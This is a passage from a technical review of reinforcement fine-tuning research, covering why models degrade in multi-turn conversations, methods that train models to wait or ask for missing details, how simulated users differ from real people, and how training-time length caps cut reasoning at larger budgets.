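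They divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on one task, which is close to its best result. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models mostly keep their ability but apply it inconsistently.

With right-or-wrong scoring, these measures make that conclusion almost inevitable. A task that a model solves in anywhere from two to eight of its ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that used to solve a task every time and now solves it three times in ten has lost 70 points of accuracy but no aptitude. Still, the small fall in aptitude means that the models could usually solve the task in at least some conversations, so they probably don't fail because they lack knowledge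 of arithmetic or databases.

The transcripts suggest that models fail because they propose full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own mistakes. A test with repeated information supports this. When the simulated user ended the conversation by restating everything, GPT-4o scored 76.6% on the four right-or-wrong tasks, up from 59.1% without the restatement. It scored 90.9% when it saw the same list in a fresh conversation, so the earlier exchanges evidently did harm even after the model had the complete request. Restating all earlier details in every message helped less, with a score of 65.3%. The practical advice for users is to start a new chat and put everything in the first message.

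Translation was an exception. Neither of the two models tested got worse when each message added two more sentences of a document to translate. Each new sentence leaves the earlier translations valid, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Spreading a task over several turns seems to do no harm if the model can finish each part as it arrives.

Few people would reveal exactly one fact per message, which may make the test look unfairly harsh, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became much less reliable in a smaller experiment where Laban and colleagues split a task into just two pieces. They believe their results underestimate the problem, because the simulated user always supplies everything eventually and never gives up or misunderstands. That is plausible, but a real user might also notice a wrong assumption and object to it, which the simulator had no instruction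 to do.

### What reinforcement learning contributes

The experiment shows a gap but doesn't identify its cause. It compares finished models with different training histories and doesn't test any model both before and after RFT, so it lacks two of the four scores needed to calculate a mismatch gap. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61% of their single-turn performance, compared with an average of 61% across all fifteen models. These results don't suggest that reasoning training makes the problem worse, but they can't rule it out.

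Two studies with before-and-after comparisons suggest that RFT contributes to some extent, which would fit the idea that complete questions give models an incentive to guess. *ICPO* (2026) reports that models trained with standard RLVR tend to answer underspecified mathematics questions confidently instead of asking for clarification. It also finds that conversations go better when the first answer attempt comes later, but this is weaker evidence because a later attempt can also draw on more information. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models that repeat their first answer after being told it is wrong. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, single-turn training with GRPO reduced the share of distinct answers from 38.0% to 15.4%. A model that sticks to its first answer will also struggle when a later message changes the problem.

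By contrast, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found that models trained on single turns did well in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, while training on several turns damaged single-turn reasoning. They limit this conclusion to tasks with complete information, where later messages contain only basic feedback. Their findings are compatible with the earlier ones if the harm comes mainly from training models on complete requests and then giving them incomplete ones.

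### Rewarding a model for waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, included multi-turn conversations in reinforcement learning. They split 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems into pieces and used three kinds of rollout. In the first, the model gets the whole problem at once. In the second, it gets one piece per message and receives a reward of 1 if its last answer is correct. In the third, the conversation stops before the model has all the pieces, and it receives a reward of 1 only if its last response contains the word "Abstain".

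At any turn before the last, the model cannot predict whether the conversation is about to end, so its best policy is to judge from the content whether it has enough information.

Training follows a curriculum because long conversations rarely produce a correct answer at first, which would leave GRPO with little to learn from. The model starts with complete problems, and its average reward on them sets a baseline. It then gets problems split into two pieces and moves on to three, four and five, each time after its average reward reaches 80% of that baseline. In the final stage, the number of pieces varies at random. During the conversational stages, one rollout in ten is unsolvable.

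The next table shows accuracy before and after training for Qwen3-8B, answering without written reasoning. The training data contained no database or tool tasks.

| Task | All pieces at once | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 88.4 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 82.2 |
| Programming | 60.0 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 |
| Database queries | 76.0 → 77.6 | 46.1 → 63.2 |
| Calls to software tools | 99.0 → 97.4 | 48.5 → 52.3 |

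The improvement was almost entirely in conversations. It transferred to database queries, which the model hadn't practised, but hardly to tool calls. The study's headline figures, 62.6% before training and 75.1% after, are accuracy in conversation as a percentage of accuracy when the model gets all the information at once, averaged over the four tasks. When information was still missing, the trained model said so in 73.4% of cases, up from 33.5% before training, as judged by GPT-4o.

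A test on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B separates the effects of the two rewards. Training on conversations with only the accuracy reward raised the ratio from 58.8% to 64.3% but lowered the abstention rate from 23.0% to 17.4%. This reward therefore made the model slightly less likely to say that information was missing, even though the training took place in conversation. Using unsolvable conversations for a tenth of the rollouts raised the ratio to 71.9% and the abstention rate to 68.4%. When they made up half of the rollouts, the model abstained in 92.8% of unsolvable cases, but the ratio fell to 27.4% because the model had largely stopped solving problems.

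The evidence for the curriculum is less consistent. Random lengths from the start gave a ratio of 63.2%, well below the full method's 71.9%. But a curriculum with an easier standard of 60% for moving on gave only 40.9%, worse than both no curriculum and the untrained model. Moving on too early might explain a small benefit but is unlikely to explain a large loss, so the exact numbers may vary considerably between runs.

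The reward also does not encourage the model to ask good questions. The next piece arrives whatever the model writes, so a well-chosen question earns no more reward than the word "Abstain".

### A model as its own teacher

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, start from the observation that a model that fails in conversation often succeeds when it sees the same information all at once. They use the model's single-turn answers to train its behaviour in conversation. The method addresses the mismatch, but it is not a form of RFT because it doesn't use a verifier's reward.

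The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics problems split into pieces. While information is missing, the example responses postpone the answer, at first in general terms and later by asking for the specific detail. A judge model confirms that this detail is missing and necessary. Each example ends with a correct answer that the model itself gave when it received the pieces as a bulleted list.

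After this stage the model tends to postpone too much, and a second stage corrects that. The model writes its own responses throughout a conversation until it has all the pieces. Meanwhile a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, answers the bulleted list. Training then compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position t of the teacher's answer Y:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{list}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{conversation}}\big)$$

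D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move further apart. If only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the model in conversation gives it 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.10. The loss shrinks as the model's probability approaches the teacher's. Each token in the answer provides its own signal, whereas Li and colleagues use a single reward for a whole conversation.

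| Model | All at once | One piece per message | Share of original single-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 → 82.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 → 77.8 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4 | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 92% |

On school mathematics, all five models reached between 92% and 100% of their original single-turn accuracy in conversation. But the smallest model lost 7.6 points when it got the whole problem at once, while changes in the other four were within the margin of error. Conversations also used up to a third fewer tokens, because the models asked brief questions instead of writing long answers based on guesses.

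Supervised fine-tuning alone raised Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second stage raised it to 71.7%. The model reached only 60.0% when the second stage used prewritten intermediate responses instead of its own. A model seems to learn more from recovering in conversations it has produced itself.

The 92–100% reported for Found in Conversation is not directly comparable with the reinforcement learning method's 75.1%, because the first range covers mathematics and the second figure averages four tasks. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B. On mathematics problems given in pieces, it reached 79.2% with Li and colleagues' method and 78.7% with Chen and colleagues' method, from nearly the same starting score. Chen and colleagues' method did much better on tool calls, at 85.0% against 49.3%, but there it had a further round of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of the target task, and some of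 the gain came from learning the required format. After this round, Phi-4 scored 89.0% on tool calls in conversation, compared with its original 67.3% when given everything at once.

Neither team tested its models with real people. In both evaluations, a language model played a cooperative user who eventually supplied every detail. Chen and colleagues also simulated a user who gives false numbers and later corrects them, and one trained model performed about as well with this user as with the ordinary one. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) includes such corrections in the conversations it uses for reinforcement learning. The effect of multi-turn training on other abilities also needs checking. In *TurnWise* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on synthetic conversations narrowed the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance but lowered scores on IFEval and MMLU. Preference tuning largely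 avoided these losses.

### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well user simulators imitate people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but here 451 people also did so in 165 tasks, with three people per task. The researchers compared them with 31 language models playing the customer in the same tasks, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

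The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users. Most general-purpose simulators inflated that rate, and the highest reached 77.8%, a difference of about 14 points.

In one conversation, a person returning an air purifier was asked for a name and postcode and typed only those. GPT-4o in the same role wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns, where the person took eight. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to become blunt, while simulators politely suggested something else. *AutoSim* (2026) found a similar difference in search, where a simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users.

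To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four describe behaviour: communication style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several measurements, and each measurement compares the simulator's value M with the human value H:

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

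GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of messages and people used them in 15.3%, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The fifth score reflects how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people across easy and hard tasks. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, compared with 92.7 between different groups of people. Most of the difference is in style and ratings. On agent success at each level of difficulty, GPT-4o differed from people by an average of 0.096, slightly more than the 0.081 between groups of people. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a customer and still give a usable estimate of success, which the single index doesn't show. Several behavioural scores also depend on matching words and phrases,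 so a change of plan, for example, can be counted as a reaction to an error.

Asking for more realism didn't help much. When a prompt told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration, the model became less polite, as intended. But it expressed too much doubt, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

The study also tested the rule-based reward. In τ-bench, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected state and 0 otherwise. People judged the task a success in 70.6% of conversations with a reward of 0. In a third of conversations with a reward of 1, they called it a failure or only a partial success. People were therefore no more likely to consider the task done when the check passed than when it failed. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same for both groups.

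Both the participants and the program could be wrong. The participants couldn't see the expected database, so an agent could book the wrong fare and still satisfy the customer. The program may also reject a good solution, and later audits found errors in this version of τ-bench. Correct refusals added to the disagreement, because the program usually gave a reward of 1 when the agent properly explained that company policy ruled out a request, even though the customer didn't get what they had asked for. Passing the database check is different from satisfying the customer, much as passing tests is different from satisfying a project's maintainers. RFT that rewards only the database check doesn't reward the agent for improving the customer's experience.

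### What kind of simulator trains a better assistant

An unrealistic simulator might still be good enough for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training several assistants that differed only in the simulator they practiced with. They trained each assistant from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using GRPO, on conversations with up to five user messages. Two language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10. These models were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to find out.

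All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The most common kind is just prompted to play a user. Another was fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

In the test with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement. Over at least five turns, each saw responses from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained model (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained model and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator. Both advantages are modest but clearly above chance, and the test covered only a small model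 and writing tasks.

The role-play-trained assistant had looked excellent in training. The next table shows the judges' scores for each assistant's conversations with different simulators, rescaled to 0–100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned, unseen in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

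The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20.0 points with that simulator and 12.0 with the fine-tuned one, a mismatch gap of −8.0, which counts as partial transfer. It showed no detectable gain with people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 21.6 points with that simulator and 20.2 with the role-playing one, a gap of only −1.4. The same judges rewarded both assistants, so a flaw in the judges can't by itself explain why only the second assistant improved with people.

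More elaborate role-play helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of real requests scored automatically against checklists, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained model 55.4% of the time. Using real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas such as an impatient user raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of the time. Its advantage over the one trained with basic role-play was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on responding to the user's behavior.

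Assistants trained with role-playing simulators from the newer, stronger Qwen3 family, at 14 and 32 billion parameters, were not significantly better than those trained with the older one. Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants, with the share of checklist items satisfied rising from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 64.8% at 32 billion. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports the best WildBench results for assistants trained with a learned simulator, and found that rewards from that simulator worked better than rewards from a separate judge.

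These results seem at odds with the User-Sim Index, on which UserLM-8B, another simulator fine-tuned on WildChat users, scored only 62.0, below most of the well-known role-playing models. The tasks may explain this, because a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, which fine-tuning on casual chat doesn't teach. Another possible explanation is that a simulator can expose an assistant to a useful variety of behaviour without matching people's average behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) offers some support for attending to variety. On coding and writing tasks, two simulators with complementary habits came closer to the range of real behaviour together than either did alone.

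Suh and colleagues argue for judging a simulator by how well assistants trained with it perform with real people. Since that requires a new user study for each simulator, they suggest first testing the assistant against simulators it didn't train with. In their experiment, this test would have revealed the role-play-trained assistant's weakness before any participant used it.

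## A cap on answer length in training, larger budgets in use

RFT normally cuts off any rollout that reaches a fixed length, the rollout cap. This can teach a model to be brief even when it later gets the same prompt with room to write more. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. When tested with the same limit, its solve rate on competition problems was 34.8 percentage points higher than its starting model's, but when both models could write about 64,000 tokens, it was 30.2 points lower.

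In testing or use, a token budget limits answer length as the cap does in training, and a user with a hard problem may be willing to pay for a budget many times larger than the cap.

### One set of answers, many budgets

Zavidnyi and colleagues used GRPO to train three small open models that reason in writing before they answer: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. The training data was the competition problems of DeepScaleR. They capped each rollout at 4k or 8k tokens for Qwen and 1k or 2k for the other two. A rollout that reached the cap without an answer scored zero. They trained each of the six combinations of model and cap three times, with different random seeds.

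The researchers tested on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American math competition, generating three answers per problem with a limit of 64k tokens. They then calculated the score for every smaller budget from these same answers, counting an answer only if it was correct and complete within that budget. Testing at many budgets therefore takes hardly more compute than testing at the largest one.

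The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen, averaged over the three seeds.

| Token budget | Starting model | Trained with a 4k cap | Trained with an 8k cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 0.0 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| 4k | 1.1 | 35.9 | 24.3 |
| 8k | 7.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| 16k | 38.9 | 47.6 | 53.7 |
| 32k | 65.6 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| 64k | 78.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 |

The trained models stopped improving at larger budgets because they ended their answers without using the extra tokens. With 64k tokens available, the starting Qwen model used 27.3k on average, while the one trained with a 4k cap used 5.0k. Gemma and Nemotron behaved the same way. The next table gives average lengths at the largest budget, which is 64k for Qwen and 16k for Gemma and Nemotron.

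| Model and cap | Gain at the cap | Gain at the largest budget | Mismatch gap | Mean length before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4k | +34.8 | −30.2 | −65.0 | 27.3k → 5.0k |
| Qwen, 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 | −67.0 | 27.3k → 6.2k |
| Gemma, 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 | −35.7 | 6.9k → 1.1k |
| Gemma, 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 | −35.4 | 6.9k → 1.9k |
| Nemotron, 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 | −48.7 | 6.1k → 1.0k |
| Nemotron, 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 | −25.7 | 6.1k → 2.0k |

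All 18 runs showed the reversal, so it isn't an accident of one seed. The sizes of the mismatch gaps should be read more cautiously. At 4k the Qwen starting model scored almost nothing because it finished almost none of its answers, so the gain at the cap partly measures whether the model finishes. The loss at 64k doesn't have this problem, since the starting model finished 93% of its answers at that budget.

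In all six combinations, the trained model was still ahead at twice its cap and fell behind only at four or eight times the cap. A developer who tests only at the training cap, or even at twice that, would see a clear improvement and miss the reversal. Zavidnyi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy and output length at several budgets.

They call the effect budget internalization, but the models didn't learn an exact limit. About 22% of the answers from Qwen trained with a 4k-token cap exceeded it, although only 1% exceeded 8k. The measurements can't show whether a model represents the cap or has just become more likely to write short answers.

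The effect also appeared when training used puzzles from 104 automatic generators instead of mathematics, with AIME again as the test. Qwen went from 31.1 points ahead at its 4k cap to 25.0 behind at 64k, and Gemma went from 21.7 ahead at 2k to 15.0 behind at 16k. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its cap and still ended 10.6 behind. These runs used one seed each.

### Tasks on which brevity is cheap

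The loss was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. With a 64k budget, Qwen trained on mathematics with the 8k cap scored 2.2 points below its starting model on GPQA and 1.0 below on LiveCodeBench. Its average answer shrank from 11.2k to 4.6k tokens on GPQA and from 38.3k to 8.3k on LiveCodeBench. Many users would accept losing one or two points to cut their bill by more than half. These savings are a side effect of the cap, whereas rewards for short reasoning, like the one that also improved abstention, are designed to produce them.

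Training Qwen with a tighter cap of 4k lowered its scores more, by about nine points on each test. Nemotron, however, scored 4.0 points higher on GPQA after training with the 2k cap than before, even with a 64k budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that such questions often need less reasoning than the starting models give them, so much of the text that training removed was of little use.

That explanation is more convincing for GPQA than for LiveCodeBench. At 64k, the Qwen starting model had not finished 45% of its programming answers, and these counted as failures. When the researchers interrupted it there and made it write its program from the reasoning it had so far, its score rose from 44.4% to 54.3%. The model trained at 8k scored 43.4%, so the starting model could evidently solve about 11 percentage points more of the problems, though it used four times as many tokens.

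### How a cap teaches brevity

Much of this is due to the reward. Suppose two of eight rollouts reach the right answer and six hit the cap. GRPO then makes every token in all six less likely, even if some of those rollouts were a few hundred tokens from a correct solution. If all eight hit the cap, the model learns nothing from the group. Long reasoning therefore becomes less likely on the problems that a shorter attempt can sometimes solve.

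This situation was common in these runs. Before training, Qwen's median answer to a DeepScaleR problem was about 19k tokens, and 79% of its answers were longer than 8k. If each rollout independently had a 21% chance of finishing within 8k tokens, 85% of groups would contain at least one finished answer among the truncated ones.

Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of Qwen's training at 8k at a time to find out which part matters. They also tried supervised fine-tuning in place of RFT. The table gives AIME accuracy. Each version had a single training run and sixteen answers per problem, so the scores differ slightly from those above. Most scores have a 95% confidence interval of about ten points either way, so differences of a few points mean little.

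| Version | 8k budget | 32k budget | 64k budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Truncated rollouts left out of the update | 38.3 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | 44.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Forced answers for truncated rollouts | 7.0 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
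| Fixed length normalisation (Dr.GRPO) | 48.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Weak KL penalty (0.001) | 47.1 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Stronger KL penalty (0.01) | 32.4 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| Supervised, naturally short answers | 7.8 | 63.5 | 83.0 |
| Supervised, answers cut off at 4k | 18.5 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

The loss was smaller with easier training problems. On the school problems of GSM8K, only 24% of Qwen's answers exceeded 8k tokens before training, and the trained model ended 6.8 points behind at 64k instead of 22.3. But the share of truncated answers can't be the only factor, because it was 99% on the hardest collection and the final loss there was about the same as with DeepScaleR. This is possibly because many groups in that collection consisted entirely of truncated rollouts, at least early in training, and so provided no training signal.

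The obvious fix is loss masking, which leaves truncated rollouts out of the update so that the model is no longer penalized for reaching the cap. Masking reduced the drop at 64k only from 22.3 to 19.1 points, and it lowered the result at 8k by 12 points. The penalty on long reasoning therefore can't fully explain the drop. Even with masking, training rewards only answers shorter than the cap.

Many recipes instead penalize answers that run too long, as Tülu 3's did. The version tested here, from a recipe called DAPO, raises the penalty from 0 to 1 over the last 512 tokens before the cap. It increased the accuracy loss at 64k tokens to 28.8 points and didn't improve accuracy at 8k.

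Forced-answer training was the only change to the treatment of truncated rollouts that nearly removed the loss. When a rollout reached the cap, the training program ended its reasoning, added the opening words of an answer and allowed up to 120 more tokens for the rest. The model could then earn the reward without learning to finish on its own, and it didn't learn to. Its scores stayed close to those of the starting model at every budget. The test didn't force answers, so these scores wouldn't show whether training had improved the forced ones.

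Another possible cause was GRPO's formula, which averages the update over the tokens of a response. Each token therefore gets more of the reward in a short correct answer and less of the penalty in a long wrong one. Switching to Dr.GRPO, which divides by a fixed number instead, made almost no difference, so this bias doesn't explain the effect.

The KL penalty had no noticeable effect at the weak setting. At ten times that strength, it reduced the loss at 64k to 8.6 points but also cut the gain at 8k from 41.3 to 23.2 points.

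Zavidnyi and colleagues correctly conclude that no version combined the full gain at the cap with the starting model's accuracy at 64k. The 32k results, in the middle column of the table, are more encouraging. The model trained on GSM8K and the one with the stronger KL penalty both scored four to five points above the starting model at 32k, and both were well ahead of it at 8k. The 32k margins are within the error, so both models may only tie with the starting model at that budget. Still, a developer whose users rarely need more than 32k tokens would have good reason to prefer either of them to standard GRPO.

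### The same effect without reinforcement learning

The last two rows of the table come from supervised fine-tuning on Qwen's own correct responses, all of them up to about 4k tokens long. For one training set, the researchers used responses that the model had finished within that length by itself. For the other, they took longer responses, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, forced the model to answer and kept the responses whose answers were correct.

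Training on naturally short answers slightly raised accuracy at 64k over the starting model but did not improve it at 8k. Training on the cut answers lowered accuracy at 64k by 38.4 points, more than any of the reinforcement learning runs did. The effect is therefore not specific to RFT, since imitating reasoning that breaks off in the middle can also produce it.

This is hard to reconcile with the loss-masking result. Masked GRPO also rewards only answers that the model finished by itself, yet it produced most of the loss. The difference may be that the supervised set was fixed. It came from the original model and covered problems that model already answered briefly. GRPO samples new rollouts after every update, so a slight preference for short answers can produce shorter rollouts, which training then reinforces again. GRPO also makes finished wrong answers less likely, and the supervised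 runs included no such answers. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

### Forcing an early answer, and forcing more reasoning

A model that scores 1% at 4k because it never finishes may still have done most of the necessary work. To test this, Zavidnyi and colleagues used budget forcing, a technique from the developers of the s1 model. They stopped the Qwen starting model at 4,096 tokens, ended its reasoning, added a cue such as "Final Answer:" and let it write a short answer. They allowed 120 extra tokens for this on AIME, 16 on GPQA and 1,024 on LiveCodeBench, and gave the unforced starting model the same total for comparison.

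| Test, about 4k tokens | Starting model | Starting model, forced to answer | Trained with a 4k cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0 | 60.3 | 67.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3 | 19.8 | 31.1 |
| AIME | 0.6 | 9.4 | 35.9 |

On GPQA, forcing raised accuracy by 56.2 points without training, close to nine tenths of the gain from RFT, so training there mostly got the model to answer in time. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of the forced answers were presumably lucky, but the model had clearly worked out many of them. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and guessing almost never works, forcing recovered only about a quarter of the gain. RFT must have taught the model to reach correct answers in fewer steps, which is an improvement for anyone with a small budget.

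The benefit of forcing depends on how often a model reaches the token limit. On GPQA with a 4k-token limit, forcing raised Nemotron's accuracy by 21.9 points. Gemma nearly always finishes these questions within that limit, and its accuracy fell by 3.0 points with forcing.

In the opposite test, the researchers checked whether the trained model could still reason at length when kept from stopping. They deleted its final answer, reopened its reasoning, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. At 64k, this left accuracy unchanged on AIME and raised it by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

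They conclude that training compressed the reasoning itself, rather than only teaching the model to stop early. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the four interruptions added only about 2,600 tokens on average. The model still used less than 8k tokens on AIME, compared with 27k for the starting model. The test shows that "Wait" doesn't bring back long reasoning, but not how well the trained model would do if it reasoned for 27k tokens.

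Stating the budget in the prompt didn't help much either. The starting model still wrote 23.4k tokens on average when told that it had 4k. The researchers also trained a version with a 4k cap and that statement in every prompt, hoping that it would learn to be brief only when told to. It wrote 2.5k tokens with the statement and 5.6k without it, so its answers had mostly become shorter in general. Its accuracy without the statement was 52.2%, compared with 76.1% for the starting model in the same experiment.

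### Models that gain beyond their cap

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with caps of up to 16k tokens, and the model kept improving with budgets of up to 32k in use. It solved 43.8% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 35.5% for its starting model.

Part of their evidence closely fits budget internalization. When they trained on easy DeepScaleR problems with a 4k cap, the model was the best of their versions at 4k but did not improve between 8k and 32k. Training with a 16k cap from the start was unstable because the rollouts were so long, and the resulting model did worse at 16k than one trained at 8k.

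Their recipe therefore raises the difficulty of the problems and the cap together. Training starts with easy problems at 8k and continues with medium and hard ones at 16k. To choose the cap for each stage, they look for the smallest length B at which doubling the budget no longer helps much:

$$J(2B)\le \kappa\, J(B)$$

J(B) is the model's accuracy on that stage's problems with a budget of B, and κ is 1.2. If a model solves 30% of the problems at 4k, 42% at 8k and 46% at 16k, then 4k is too short, because 42 is more than 1.2 × 30. A cap of 8k is long enough, because 46 is less than 1.2 × 42.

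This rule explains much of the difference in outcomes. The Qwen3.5-4B starting model scores 38.9% on AIME at 16k, 65.6% at 32k and 78.3% at 64k, so the rule would give a cap of 32k. Zavidnyi and colleagues chose caps of 4k and 8k so that the model would often reach the cap before finishing its answer, while Setlur and colleagues chose theirs so that the model would usually finish.

The same algorithm can also lengthen or shorten answers, depending on whether most failed rollouts end before the cap. Penalising a wrong answer that ends before the cap makes the model less likely to stop at that point and more likely to write "Wait" and check its work. Setlur and colleagues found that when they removed these penalties, answers stopped getting longer and the model made less use of a larger budget. A truncated rollout has no stopping point of its own, so penalising it discourages only the long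 reasoning.

More reasoning helps only if the model can recognise a mistake. If attempts fail independently with probability p, and the model always notices a failure and tries again, then k attempts all fail with probability p^k. With p = 0.8, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. In a number puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, a small Llama model trained with caps of 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving at eight to sixteen times those lengths, so a short cap evidently doesn't always prevent a model from using a larger budget later. In multiplication of long numbers, which the model checked poorly, sixteen times the budget added at most two points.

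The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. *e3* tested its final model at twice its last cap, which doesn't show that its curriculum would prevent a reversal. At twice the cap, the trained models in *Budget Internalization* were also still ahead of their starting models, and Qwen trained at 4k had gained another eight points. The trained models' losses appeared at larger budgets.

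### Short rounds in place of one long answer

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) agree that a fixed cap encourages early stopping. They add that a model that does write past its cap is continuing from a kind of text that was not in its training, and it often becomes repetitive. Their solution is to split the reasoning into rounds. In each round, the model reasons for up to 16k tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs and discards the reasoning. The next round starts with only the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds use up to 192k tokens, but no single round is longer than those in training.

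During training, the model goes through three rounds on a problem. The researchers pick two of the resulting summaries, have the model write eight new attempts from each, and reward the correct attempts. Later in training, they reuse stored summaries as starting points, so the model practises late rounds without generating the earlier ones each time.

They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on an edition of HMMT, another American mathematics competition, held after the starting model's release. Accuracy rose from 40% with 16k tokens to nearly 70% with 512k. The next table separates the effect of training from the effect of answering in rounds. It also includes FrontierScience, a science test that none of the training covered. The total budget across rounds was 192k tokens on HMMT and 256k on FrontierScience.

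| Training | Way of answering | HMMT | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One answer, 16k | 39.8 | 23.3 |
| Standard RFT, 32k cap | One answer, 32k | 48.3 | 21.5 |
| None | Rounds | 56.7 | 29.5 |
| Standard RFT, 32k cap | Rounds | 60.2 | 33.5 |
| RFT on rounds | Rounds | 66.3 | 34.1 |

Answering in rounds with the untrained model accounted for 16.9 of the 26.5 points gained on HMMT, and training on rounds added the other 9.6. On FrontierScience, standard RFT did almost as well as training on rounds once the model answered in rounds. Standard training had therefore left the model able to use more tokens, as long as a procedure kept it working.

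This result is compatible with budget internalization, which had little chance to occur in this set-up. Practically all of the starting model's answers ended within 16k tokens, so the cap cut off very few rollouts. A bigger budget for a single answer would therefore have barely helped the starting model, and training had no long reasoning to remove. Round length still matters. Without any training, shortening the rounds to 8k tokens made little difference, but at 4k nearly half of them ended unfinished and accuracy fell substantially.

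The method also has drawbacks. It needs a model that follows instructions well enough to summarise its work and use the summary. A reasoning model that writes much longer answers gained less from working in rounds without special training, though Wu and colleagues report that other researchers substantially improved its proofs by training it this way. They list as a limitation that training rewards each round for its own answer, which discourages rounds spent only on exploring. The method also does not always beat a single long answer. Qwen's own reasoning model of the same size scored 81.3% on AIME 2025 with an 81k budget, against 74.9% for the model trained on rounds with 192k, although those problems are older and more likely to have been in either model's training data.

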